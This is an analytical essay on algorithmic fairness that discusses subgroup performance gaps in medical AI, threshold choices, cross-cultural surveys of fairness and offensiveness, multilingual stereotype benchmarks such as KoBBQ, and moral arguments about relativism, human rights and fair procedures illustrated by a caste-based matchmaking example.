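A program's fairness can change even between units of the same hospital. In their other experiment, Schrouff and colleagues used records from a single American hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They trained a program to predict who would stay longer than three days, using 80% of the 17,641 patients from the general intensive care units, then tested it on 10,442 patients from the two heart units. The gap in performance between men and women rose from 1% to 2.7%. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7%, but an auditor who recorded only its size would have missed a change in which patients it affected. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those the program served badly in the general units, but in the heart units it served them better than others.

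Researchers often skip this kind of test. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of programs that identify which view of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. Only 27 of the studies tested the program on data from a centre that supplied none of the training data. In those studies, accuracy typically fell by about six percentage points. An average fall like this could be spread evenly across patients or concentrated in one group, and only a breakdown by group would show which.

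A program can also do well in its first hospital by relying on shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Earlier research had established that AI can infer a patient's demographic traits from a chest X-ray. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether programs in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology use such traits as shortcuts and make unfair predictions as a result, including on data from outside the places where they were trained. A shortcut can also come from the equipment. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients on one machine, which leaves a mark in the corner of the picture. A program may learn to treat the mark as a sign of illness. In a clinic that uses the same machine for everybody, it will then label healthy patients as ill.

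*The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) raises this problem about imported software for detecting tuberculosis and silicosis in the X-rays of southern Africa's former miners. It argues that accuracy predictably falls when patients, the form a disease takes or the imaging methods differ from those in the training data, and that marginalised groups usually suffer most. It proposes developing such software locally, which would help with differences in patients and equipment. But the heart units in the American hospital were already as local as possible, so locally developed software still needs testing on the patients it will serve.

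### One cut-off for everybody

A diagnostic program typically gives each patient a score, and someone then chooses the cut-off above which a patient counts as ill. Some gaps between groups come from that choice. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined programs that read chest X-rays, skin photographs and pictures of the back of the eye, using more than 700,000 images from ten public collections. To measure how well each program ranked patients, they calculated the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one. At each of the two hospitals that had recorded the race of their X-ray patients, none of the 117 chest X-ray programs showed a statistically significant difference between races in how well it ranked patients. The differences in error rates arose when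 one cut-off applied to everybody.

An invented example shows how this can happen. In one group, two ill patients score 60 and 70 and two healthy ones score 30 and 40. In another group, the ill patients score 45 and 55 and the healthy ones 15 and 25. The program ranks patients perfectly within each group, since every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one. But a cut-off of 50 flags both ill patients in the first group and only one in the second. Lowering the cut-off to 35 for the second group would flag both of its ill patients and no healthy ones, but using 35 for everyone would wrongly flag the healthy patient who scored 40.

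Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest that developers and hospitals check each group's cut-off before retraining a program. This is a simple remedy if it works, but the evidence for it is limited, because testing many programs on patients from the same two hospitals does not produce 117 independent confirmations. Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't prove that none exists, particularly for groups with few patients. And because the comparison was made within each hospital, it gives little reason to expect the ranking to stay equal after a move like the one from the United States to Colombia.

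Separate cut-offs also raise a moral question on which people can disagree even if they accept every number in the study. Two patients with the same score of 45 would get different answers because they belong to different groups. A doctor might defend this because a score of 45 is associated with illness in one group and not in the other. Someone else might object to any rule that treats patients differently by race, and might accept some extra errors to avoid one.

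### Which gaps count as failures

A system may make more errors for one group than another because that group's cases are harder. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) applies a two-stage method to address this. The researchers first look for differences in the models' performance between patient groups, then check whether the groups also differ in medically relevant ways, such as lumps visible on scans, smoking history, occupation and past illnesses. They count a performance difference as unfair if the factor behind it is unrelated to lung cancer risk, or is associated with the group only because of how the study selected patients.

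Suppose a program misses more cancers in women because the women in the study had more faint lumps, which are hard to see. Under this method, the gap would count as task difficulty if women in general have more faint lumps, but as unfairness if the study just happened to recruit women who had them. The distinction helps find causes, but it may excuse developers too easily, since they could have collected more examples of faint lumps. A missed cancer also harms a woman just as much when her case was hard. Biological and social causes can also be difficult to separate. For example, dust damages any miner's lungs, but social causes affect who works in the mines.

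The gap between age groups in the Colombian skin cases comes closest to being a failure by any standard. Everyone wants a correct diagnosis, and misdiagnosing an older patient does not make a younger patient's diagnosis more likely to be right. Some of the gap may reflect harder cases, but a clinic still has reason not to rely on the program for the patients it serves badly. Using a mark on an X-ray as a shortcut to a diagnosis is also a failure, even in the hospital where it happens to give the right answers, because the program will give wrong answers once the hospital moves the machine.

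The screening test in country B is fair by the standard of equal error rates but not by predictive parity. The purpose of a system narrows the choice of standard. Demographic parity would also count against the test, because the test flags fewer villagers than townspeople, but few people would want a screening test to flag a group more often than its rate of illness warrants. Demographic parity seems more reasonable for university places. India's quotas for Dalits and others do not require equal shares for every group, but they rest on the view that a group's share of the places is a matter of justice.

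An audit is most useful if the auditor decides beforehand how large a gap would be unacceptable, because someone who picks the limit after seeing the results can make almost any program pass. Of the 78 fetal ultrasound studies, 11 compared groups of mothers, and five of these found significant gaps of more than five percentage points, by ethnicity, body mass index or stage of pregnancy. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* reports that none of the 78 had set a limit in advance.

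Even with a limit, the result can depend on the cut-off. In the lung cancer study, a program called Sybil caught 90% of cancers with a cut-off of 0.003 on its one-year risk score. To clear 90% of the people without cancer, the cut-off had to be 0.058, about 19 times as high. A clinic that fears missing a cancer would choose a cut-off near 0.003, and a clinic with few doctors to follow up false alarms would choose one near 0.058. The first clinic would call back patients who score 0.02, and the second would send them home. If one group has many such patients and another has few, the gap between the groups will also depend on the cut-off, so an auditor needs to measure it at the cut-off the clinic uses.

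## Surveys of what people in different countries count as fair or offensive

Step 3 of the argument is that what people count as normal or fair varies with their context. Surveys can test this by putting the same question to people in several countries. National averages are only half of the evidence, because people within a country also disagree. A developer could sensibly adopt a separate standard for each country if Norwegians differed from Indians far more than from other Norwegians, but if Norwegians differed from one another almost as much, national standards would leave most of the disagreement in place.

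### Dividing six dollars

In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries whether to redistribute pay between two strangers. The polling company Gallup recruited samples in 2018 to represent each country's population, with at least 1,000 people per country and more in China, India and Russia. Each participant heard about two real workers who had done a job online. One had earned $6 and the other nothing. The participant could leave the amounts unchanged, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3.

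Participants heard one of three accounts of the workers, chosen at random. In the first, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the second, the more productive worker had earned it. The third also used a lottery, but half of any money taken from the winner was lost, so an equal split left each worker with $2.

The researchers measured the inequality that each participant left in place on a scale from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (one worker gets everything). Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper article about the study, gives worldwide averages of 0.366 when the inequality came from luck, 0.678 when it came from merit, and 0.417 when it came from luck but sharing was costly. Merit therefore raised the average about six times as much as cost did. In a draft presentation of the results, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) reported a smaller effect of merit, but it was still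 about five times the effect of cost.

People in different countries disagreed most about luck. In the draft's ranking, Norwegians left the least inequality in place after a lottery and the Chinese left the most, followed by the Vietnamese and the Indians. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release accompanying the study's publication in September 2026, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. The ranking only roughly fits the press release's contrast between Western and non-Western societies. Jordan and Egypt were among the five countries that accepted the least inequality from luck, and Croatia and Czechia were among the ten that accepted the most. When merit decided who got the money, Americans and Chinese ranked next to each other, with almost the highest acceptance of inequality in the world.

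*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three views. Egalitarians reject inequality whatever its source, meritocrats accept it if it reflects performance, and libertarians accept it even if it reflects luck. The researchers asked each participant about only one source of inequality, performance or luck, so they cannot tell which view any one person holds, but they can work out how common each view is in a country. Suppose 80% of the people asked about performance accept some inequality, and 30% of the people asked about luck do. Then 20% are egalitarians, 30% are libertarians and the remaining 50% are meritocrats. This assumes that everyone who accepts inequality due to luck also accepts inequality due to performance.

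In an earlier comparison of Norway and the United States, the same researchers found very similar shares of meritocrats in both countries. The main difference was that Norway had many more egalitarians and the United States many more libertarians. The worldwide averages also show how divided people are. An average of 0.678 for merit means at most 32% of participants insisted on equal pay, and an average of 0.366 for luck means at least 37% accepted some inequality.

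Views also differ among people who grow up in the same country. Norwegian 15-year-olds from families with little money and education were significantly more likely than their peers to share equally, even when one worker had produced more. Most Norwegian fifth graders were egalitarians, but from seventh grade onwards most children were meritocrats. *Great Plains, Few Peaks* (Bechert and Osberg, 2026) likewise describes countries in which most people hold egalitarian beliefs about fair pay and a minority does not. A developer who wanted to follow Norwegian views of fairness would still have to decide which Norwegians' views to use.

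Some disputes about fairness are disputes about facts. Almås and colleagues also asked participants what makes the rich richer than the poor in their own country, and worldwide, people thought luck played a greater role than merit. In the 2020 draft, these beliefs were uncorrelated with the decisions about the workers, although both helped to predict who wanted more redistribution. Two meritocrats can therefore disagree about whether a rich man deserves his money if one thinks he worked for it and the other thinks he was lucky. They may also disagree about a program that admits students by test scores if only one thinks the scores reflect effort. Researchers who asked only whether the program was fair could mistake this for a disagreement about standards of fairness.

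### Which lives a self-driving car should save

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Awad and colleagues, used a website to collect 40 million decisions about what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. The site was available in ten languages, and millions of people in 233 countries and territories took part. The researchers reported some overall preferences, differences between individuals, and three large clusters of countries. The differences between countries correlated with their institutions and cultural traits.

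Although the site collected forty million decisions, they came from people who chose to visit it. Gallup looked for people who would represent a country, whereas the site attracted people with an internet connection and an interest in dilemmas about car crashes. Visitors from a poor country may resemble visitors from a rich one more than they resemble their own neighbours, in which case the site would make the two countries look more alike than they are. Visitors also had to choose between two crashes, so they could not answer that a car should ignore who the victims are. The researchers may then count the choice of someone who holds that view as a preference for one kind of victim.

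Neither study asked about the decisions that cause most disputes over algorithmic bias, such as loans, exam grades and job applications. It would be risky to infer people's views on those decisions from their answers about wages or crashes. A Norwegian who objects to a lottery for wages may still think a lottery is fairer than alphabetical order for deciding which children have to wait for a teacher.

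### How often people agree that a comment is offensive

Filters for offensive language usually learn from comments that people have already labeled. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate 4,554 English comments from social media. The countries spanned eight regions, including Latin America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own.

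Agreement was low in every region. Davani and colleagues used a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters from the same region scored between 0.09 and 0.14 with one another, and between 0.09 and 0.11 with raters from other regions. In six of the eight regions, people agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders, but the difference was tiny compared with the disagreement that remained. The scores would probably be higher for ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately chose many that were likely to divide people.

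Davani and colleagues also gave the raters a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity, and sorted them into six clusters by their answers. Agreement was 0.18 in one cluster, higher than in any region, and 0.07 in another, lower than in any region. Raters with similar values therefore sometimes agreed more than raters from the same region, and sometimes less.

Davani and colleagues list three of the comments that divided the regions most, including one that blames feminism for transgender athletes. North American and Arab raters reached the same verdict on all three, while North American and Western European raters disagreed on two, so these disagreements do not fit a simple division between the West and the rest. The regional verdicts are shaky, however, because a region might have had only three raters for a given comment, and one rater changing their mind could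 have reversed the result.

All the comments were in English, and the researchers accepted only people who said they read and wrote it well. Raters from North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China, although raters from English-speaking countries might be expected to have the least trouble. Perhaps people who are less sure of their English are also less willing to admit confusion. If so, some of their ratings are based on guesses about what a comment meant.

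Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared how people label hate speech in five countries where English is an official or common language: Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. They recruited 1,061 raters and collected 1,580 posts. Five raters from each country labelled each post as hateful or not, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of the posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

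These figures need a benchmark, because panels of five would sometimes disagree even if opinion were identical in both countries. Suppose 60% of people in each country find a post hateful. A majority of a random panel of five will then judge it hateful about 68% of the time, so panels from the two countries will reach different verdicts about 43% of the time. If 90% of people in each country find the post hateful, the panels will differ less than 2% of the time.

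Lee and colleagues therefore also formed panels at random from all 25 people who had rated a post, whatever their nationality. Two of these mixed panels disagreed on about 19% of the posts, compared with 21% for panels from two different countries. The average gap is small but larger than chance would readily explain. Panels from Singapore and South Africa disagreed with each other on 26% of the posts, while Australian and British panels disagreed with each other less often than mixed ones did. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of nationality, because differences between countries also make mixed panels less predictable. Raters from the same country often disagreed too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within countries ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States.

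Raters in different countries often disagreed because they understood a post differently. Two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjective reactions, such as a rater's opinion on a divisive topic. One post contained a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Most raters in Australia, Britain and South Africa called it hateful, but most in Singapore and the United States did not. Those raters may have been more tolerant of slurs or may not have known the word. Agreement between countries was lower for posts the researchers collected from local news and discussion sites (76%) than for posts from an older, mainly American collection (80%).

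### What a majority label hides

Suppose a company asks 100 raters, 80 from a large group and 20 from a small one, whether a post is offensive.

| Group | Raters | Call the post offensive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Small group | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Everyone | 100 | 26 | 26% |

The company labels the post harmless, although nine out of ten people in the small group disagree. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not change the label, since 260 out of 1,000 would still vote "offensive." The same 26% total could come from about a quarter of each group finding the post offensive, or from most of one group and few people in the other.

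A filter trained on such labels can look better than it is. If both groups consider 50 of 1,000 posts offensive, and only the small group considers another 100 offensive, a filter that reproduces every majority label is 100% accurate by the company's standard. Judged by the majority view within the small group, it is still right about 900 posts, or 90%, but it catches only 50 of the 150 posts that the small group finds offensive.

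Real systems also match some countries' labels better than others. When Lee and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which posts were hateful, its answers matched the American majority 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean majority 74.7% of the time. A gap remained on posts where all five raters from a country agreed, with a match of 95% for the United States and 87% for Singapore, though less consistent rating in Singapore could explain part of the overall gap. Adding "in Singapore" to the question did not bring the answers closer to Singaporean opinion.

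Researchers can avoid losing minority judgements by publishing every rater's answer with some information about the rater. Davani and colleagues did this for offensive comments, and they mention DICES, a similar data set on the safety of chatbot conversations. Individual answers let a developer see who disagrees, but the developer still has to decide whose judgement the filter should follow. Davani and colleagues do not treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's, and warn that a group's tendency to find more content offensive does not by itself justify different rules for that group.

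Even a large multilingual test can have a narrow group of raters. *StereoTales* (2026) describes a test in which 23 language models wrote stories in ten languages. The researchers then searched the stories for associations between social traits. Each association received about eight ratings, and all 247 raters were from the United Kingdom. Someone in Britain might see nothing wrong with an association that people elsewhere would immediately recognise as an insult.

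### Rebuilding an American stereotype test in Korea

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a language model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information. In one item, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi outside a Walmart, and the model must answer which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. When the text does not include this information, the right answer is "unknown", and a model that tends to answer "the grandfather" is relying on a stereotype about old people. Other versions of the item include the information, to test whether the model answers correctly even when the right answer contradicts the stereotype.

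BBQ's items reflect stereotypes in the United States. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *KoBBQ*, rebuilt the test for South Korea. Four of the researchers, all native Koreans, went through the American templates and discussed each one until they agreed on what to do with it:

- They kept a template if Koreans held the same stereotype about the same group. The grandfather stayed, but a translator moved the scene to E-Mart, a Korean chain of shops, and replaced Uber with a Korean taxi app.
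- They altered a template if the stereotype existed in Korea but concerned a different group. In the American test, the stereotype of the illegal immigrant is about Latinos, so the researchers had to find out whom Koreans would think of. Drug use is associated with poor people in the American test and with rich people in Korea.
- They dropped a template if the situation made little sense in Korea. One of these was about families who hear gunshots nearby, and it tested the stereotype that Americans are obsessed with guns.

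The researchers then wrote new templates for stereotypes that BBQ did not cover, about home region, education, family structure and politics. One template is about the stereotype that people from Chungcheong province are slow. They also merged race and nationality into one category, because Koreans do not distinguish them as sharply as Americans do.

To check their choices, Jin and colleagues put each stereotype to 100 South Koreans, balanced by age and gender, and asked which group it applied to, if any. They removed an item if more than half said no such stereotype existed, or if the answers did not point clearly enough to one group. The final test has 268 templates, which produce 76,048 questions in 12 categories. They report that nobody had done a large survey like this for BBQ, the American original, or for CBBQ, a Chinese version. The Korean test is therefore better evidence of what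 Koreans recognise as a stereotype than BBQ is of what Americans recognise as one.

Dropping stereotypes that fewer than half of the respondents know has the same weakness as using a majority label. If 40% of Koreans know a stereotype about a small minority, the rule removes it, even though that is enough people to make life unpleasant for the minority. Surveying the minority itself might have kept the stereotype in.

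Language models scored differently on KoBBQ, the rebuilt test, than on a machine translation of BBQ, and most had high bias scores on the new Korean templates. A developer who only translated the American test would have missed these biases and would have tested for a stereotype about guns that means little in Korea.

But KoBBQ supports step 3 less than it might seem to, because its survey asked which stereotypes exist in Korea, not whether people believe them or find it acceptable to act on them. In both tests, the right answer is "unknown" whenever the text leaves the question open. An American and a Korean can agree that nobody should guess who takes drugs from how much money they have, even though the stereotype in each country is about a different group. So the two countries need different tests even if people in both apply the same standard.

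### Comparing stereotypes across many languages

Researchers who want to compare a model's results across languages must choose between writing separate test items for each language and using the same items for all of them, a choice Jin and colleagues did not face. With separate items, a model may score worse in Korean than in English just because the Korean items are harder. Shared items miss local stereotypes.

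*MBBQ* (2024) takes the second approach. It translates part of BBQ into Dutch, Spanish and Turkish and keeps only stereotypes that hold in all four languages. It also includes a matching set of questions with first names in place of social groups. If a model does badly in Turkish even on those questions, the cause is probably its poor Turkish. Comparing languages this way is cleaner than comparing BBQ with KoBBQ, but it cannot detect a stereotype that exists only in Turkey.

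*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski et al., 2025) used translation software to extend a test of 16 gender stereotypes to English and 29 other European languages. In all 24 models and all the languages, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Some of this uniformity may reflect stereotypes that Europeans share. Some may come from the method, because a translated list of 16 stereotypes would miss any that only Estonians, for example, hold. A model could also carry associations from its English training text into Estonian, and then its results would be weak evidence of what Estonians think.

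Other researchers have collected stereotypes from many places at once. For *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate stereotypes and then asked people in 23 regions to check them, which produced more than 25,000 stereotypes in 20 languages. This method covers many regions with little effort, but local people can only reject stereotypes the model generated and may not notice which ones are missing. For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) gathered stereotypes from 37 regions and translated all of them into 16 languages, so that a researcher can test, for example, whether a model repeats a Russian stereotype when someone writes to it in Spanish. They found significant differences between models and between languages.

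SHADES contains 304 stereotypes, along with people's judgements about the languages and regions in which each one is current. Grammar limits how researchers can use them. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) describes a method that swaps one social group for another and compares a model's responses. The method works only if the rest of the sentence can stay the same. "Working women can't be good mothers" can't be used, because a sentence about men would need the word "fathers". After removing such cases and those with an unsuitable word order, the researchers had 194 stereotypes left in English and 158 in Chinese. An auditor who compared the average scores in the two languages would be comparing partly different sets of stereotypes.

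*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews these and similar tests and finds that stereotyping varies across languages with no single pattern. It also notes that researchers have concentrated on a limited number of languages. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence about a model's behaviour in Korean, and an auditor cannot correct for the difference with a general rule.

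### Translation, samples and second thoughts

A survey question can mean different things in different countries, even if the translation is good. Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists who ran the experiment on workers' pay, told Science Norway (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*) that people in some cultures do not believe in luck and see a purpose in every event. Someone who thinks this way might leave the $6 with the lottery winner because they believe the winner was meant to have it. The researchers would count this as a libertarian choice, although the person may not think undeserved gains are fair.

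A follow-up experiment makes it less likely that the gap between Norway and China is specific to one questionnaire. Urban (2025) reports in *Fair or Unfair?* that researchers asked more than 6,000 adults in Norway and Shanghai about two children who had done the same task, only one of whom had received money. The Norwegians were far more inclined to even out the payments. According to Tungodden, the Chinese adults accepted almost as much inequality from luck between five-year-olds as between adults, while the Norwegians accepted practically none. However, Shanghai is one of China's richest cities, so its residents cannot represent the whole country.

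Davani and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used English in every country, which avoided translation but limited who could answer. Fluent English speakers in Egypt or Brazil are probably more educated than others there and may have spent more time on American websites, which would make the regions look more similar than they are. Lee and colleagues also point out that Singapore has Chinese, Malay and Indian residents, whom their study treats as one group. Davani and colleagues did not analyse caste, so they group Dalits and Brahmins together in the "Indian Cultural Sphere". If Dalits and Brahmins tend to find different comments offensive, the difference will look like random disagreement within the region.

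Surveys also cannot show that an answer is right. A survey might find that most people in a country approve of paying women less, but that would not show that the practice is fair.

Surveys also don't usually show whether people would stand by their answers after thinking them over. Almås and colleagues found that people in more unequal countries accepted more inequality in the experiment. These people may have built unequal societies because they approve of inequality, or they may have got used to what they saw around them, as seems to have happened to the Indian borrowers who thanked the lenders that overcharged them. *Attitudes to inequality* describes experiments in which experience changed people's choices. People who had just lost a contest gave significantly more to losers in a similar situation. In an American trial that randomly assigned small children to preschool, those who attended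 were more egalitarian than the others more than two years after the programme ended. If losing one contest can change what someone considers a fair division, a single survey answer is a poor guide to what that person would accept after hearing the other side. Researchers could find out by giving participants the facts and the best objections to their view, letting them argue about it, and then asking the question again.

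## Moral arguments about when a bias is wrong and for whom

If researchers gave people the facts and the best objections to their views, and those people still disagreed about what is fair, this would be better evidence of deep disagreement than a survey. But some standard of fairness could still be correct, and developers would still have to decide what to do where the local standard harms some of the people who live by it.

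A hypothetical matchmaking site in an Indian town can serve as a test case. A tenth of its users are Dalits. Of the others, 60%, including Lalit, want to marry within their own caste, and 40%, including Kiran, do not care about caste. The site's software learned from past matches that men from other castes seldom reply to Dalit women, so it shows Dalit women only to Dalit men. Jaya, a Dalit engineer, would be happy to meet Kiran, but neither ever sees the other's profile.

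If 1,000 men use the site, 100 of them can see Jaya's profile. If each man could decide for himself whether to filter by caste, 460 would see it. The preferences of men like Lalit therefore account for 540 of the 900 men who never see her profile. The site hides it from the other 360 only because they resemble Lalit.

### From disagreement to "no standard is correct"

Lalit's parents think the ranking is fair, and Jaya thinks it is an insult. Someone might conclude, as on the ambitious reading of step 5, that neither is right because there is no correct standard. Disagreement alone does not establish this, so the argument needs an extra premise:

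1. People disagree about whether the ranking is fair.
2. If there were a correct standard of fairness, people would agree on it.
3. So there is no correct standard.

The second premise is more plausible if it concerns only people who have the same evidence, reason without mistakes and want to do the right thing. But then the first premise must also be about such people, and nobody has shown that they would disagree about the ranking. Lalit's parents may believe that marriages between castes usually fail, which is a factual claim. They may also have an interest in a custom that gives their family a high rank. Some of the disagreement would probably disappear if everyone met these conditions, but nobody knows how much.

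Even the improved second premise is open to doubt. Careful philosophers have long disagreed about whether lasting disagreement shows that there is no correct answer. If it does, then that question has no correct answer either, and the premise is not true. A relativist can avoid this problem by applying the premise only to moral questions, but then has to explain why morality is different.

### The case for relativism and the universalist reply

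The best case for moral relativism is that it explains why some moral disagreements are so hard to settle. Scientists who disagree can often name an observation that would settle the matter. Jaya and Lalit's parents might agree on every fact about the site and still have no such test. People also tend to approve of the marriage customs they grew up with. A relativist thinks the simplest explanation is that moral standards belong to ways of life and that no standard exists outside them. Relativists sometimes compare morality with motion. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, and it makes no sense to ask whether the passenger is really moving. In the same way, the ranking could be fair relative to one outlook and unfair relative to another.

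A relativist can still criticise the town's norms for being inconsistent or for resting on false beliefs about Dalits, and oppose the ranking by his or her own standards. Relativism also does not require tolerance, since "everyone should respect other cultures" would be a universal rule.

Relativism, however, would give the site's developer little help. Jaya lives in the same town as Lalit's parents, so the developer can't appeal to the local norm without specifying whose norm it is. If it is the majority's, the majority can make its treatment of a minority right by approving of it. If each person's outlook counts separately, the ranking is fair relative to some users and unfair relative to others, and the developer still has to choose a ranking.

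Universalists reply that some treatment wrongs people whatever the local norm. Jaya wants a partner, but because of the family she was born into, the site keeps her from men who would be glad to meet her. She has reason to object even if all her neighbours approve. Coeckelbergh (2025), in a paper on global AI ethics, gives universalists a further argument: human beings share needs and interests, and AI can worsen discrimination in any country, even though the victims differ. An article from United Nations University adds that the ethical judgements of different cultures are more alike than different, and mentions honesty, compassion and caring. But people who share a value may apply it differently. Lalit's parents also value caring, and they may think they are caring for their son when they keep him from marrying a Dalit.

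The most embarrassing problem for universalists is that colonial powers also claimed to bring universal values. Coeckelbergh warns that non-Western countries may see global AI ethics as another form of imperialism. This is a good reason to distrust particular universal claims, especially those that suit the people making them, but it is a poor argument for relativism. Anyone who thinks it was wrong to impose foreign values on a colony, even if the coloniser's standards at the time allowed it, already accepts at least one norm that applies to everyone.

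### A minimum of human rights

One middle position sets a universal minimum and leaves everything above it to local custom. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong describes two ways people with bad intentions can use culture to escape ethical demands. They can say that the local culture lacks a value such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. Human rights are meant to block both excuses. But Wong also criticises defenders of the human rights approach to AI for neglecting cultural differences, and argues that they have to consider cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons.

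The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives adults the right to marry without limits based on race, nationality or religion, and requires the free consent of both spouses, so nobody may force Lalit to marry within his caste. It is less clear whether Jaya has a right to appear in anyone's search results. A general ban on discrimination might cover the site, but someone would first have to decide whether a search result is more like a public service or a private introduction.

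Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, therefore argues that the Universal Declaration cannot replace ethics. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* replies, in effect, that human rights are more than a list, since they are already widely accepted and courts have spent decades working out what fairness requires in particular cases. This experience would help a judge with the matchmaking site, but perhaps not a developer who must choose between two kinds of unfairness before any case reaches court. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that policy documents on AI give little guidance on that choice.

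Critics also call human rights too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract, charges that the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha sets out to rebut. Jaya disagrees with Lalit's parents partly about individualism. The parents believe a marriage joins two families, so they expect a say in it. A minimum of rights can accommodate much of this, since the parents may still advise their son, introduce him to women they like and disapprove of his choice, but not coerce him. The charge of abstraction is harder to answer. Coeckelbergh cites a criticism that people have used human dignity to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly. Lalit's parents could likewise say that a marriage outside the caste offends their family's dignity.

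Coeckelbergh also mentions the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose minimum consists of capabilities, or what people are really able to do and be. Communities may realise these in different ways. For example, one town might introduce couples through their families and another through an app, as long as everyone has a real chance of finding a partner. This standard gives a clearer reason to object to the site than a formal right to marry does, because hiding Jaya greatly reduces her chances but doesn't take away her right.

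Countries might also agree on a minimum for practical reasons. Coeckelbergh suggests they could accept a few rules for AI to avoid conflict, much as Thomas Hobbes thought people would accept a government. But this kind of agreement mainly protects those who could cause conflict if left out. Jaya cannot threaten anyone, and the government that negotiates for her may care more about Lalit's parents.

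### Fair procedures

Another middle position seeks a fair way to choose a standard without first identifying the right one. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong argues that because fairness measures can conflict mathematically, choosing one favours some people's interests over others'. Wong concludes that the choice is political and that everyone it significantly affects should have a say, directly or through representatives.

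Wong borrows a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for healthcare, where no country can pay for every treatment and reasonable people disagree about which to refuse. It has four conditions:

- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are public. Wong adds that ordinary people must be able to understand who gains and who loses.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can justify to one another, would accept as relevant.
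- Revision and appeal: people can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
- Regulation: a public body makes sure that the other conditions are met.

Critics object that nobody has defined "fair-minded". Wong therefore considers replacing the relevance condition with one proposed by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which requires decision-makers to seek reasons that every reasonable person can accept. In practice, they should choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. They must not override those people's claims just to make society as a whole more efficient.

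Suppose users of the matchmaking site rate three designs from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (ideal). Of these users, 54% are like Lalit, 36% are like Kiran and 10% are like Jaya.

| Design | Lalit | Kiran | Jaya | Average of all users | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide Dalit women from other castes | 9 | 6 | 1 | 7.1 | 1 |
| Let each user filter by caste | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Leave caste out altogether | 2 | 7 | 8 | 4.4 | 2 |

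An operator who wants the highest average would go on hiding Jaya. Badano's rule favours the optional filter, because its lowest rating is the highest of the three. But this result depends on counting Lalit's rating of 2. If no reasonable person could object to a site that leaves caste out, his ratings should not count, and the rule would then favour the third design, with a lowest rating of 7.

Wong's procedure cannot settle whether Lalit's objection counts, because Wong assumes that the competing interests are morally justifiable. That is a fair assumption for patients competing for treatment, but in a dispute about caste, the two sides disagree mainly about whether those interests are justifiable.

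*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) argues that people who make decisions by algorithm owe the people they decide about a justification based on public reason, the idea that those who exercise power should justify it by principles that people with different religions and philosophies can all accept. By this test, the site could not justify hiding Jaya by telling her that Dalits are impure, because that relies on a doctrine she has no reason to accept. It could tell her that men from other castes seldom reply, which is a reason anyone can understand. But that is a bad reason for hiding her from Kiran, and hiding her from Lalit for that reason only passes on a preference that may itself rest on the doctrine.

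### Whether calling an algorithm biased imposes a view on others

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* extends the demand for public reasons to the critics of algorithms. When a regulator, an ethics committee or a campaigner calls an algorithm biased, they usually imply that someone must repair it, compensate its victims or restrict its use. The paper argues that people trying to exert power over others may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are imposing their will on others, like someone who demands that everybody keep the Sabbath.

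The paper counts a disagreement as reasonable only if both sides are rational, have equally good evidence, care enough about morality, and still disagree when they reason flawlessly. The argument for relativism relied on nearly the same conditions, but the paper accepts that there are moral truths and concludes that being right does not always entitle someone to make demands.

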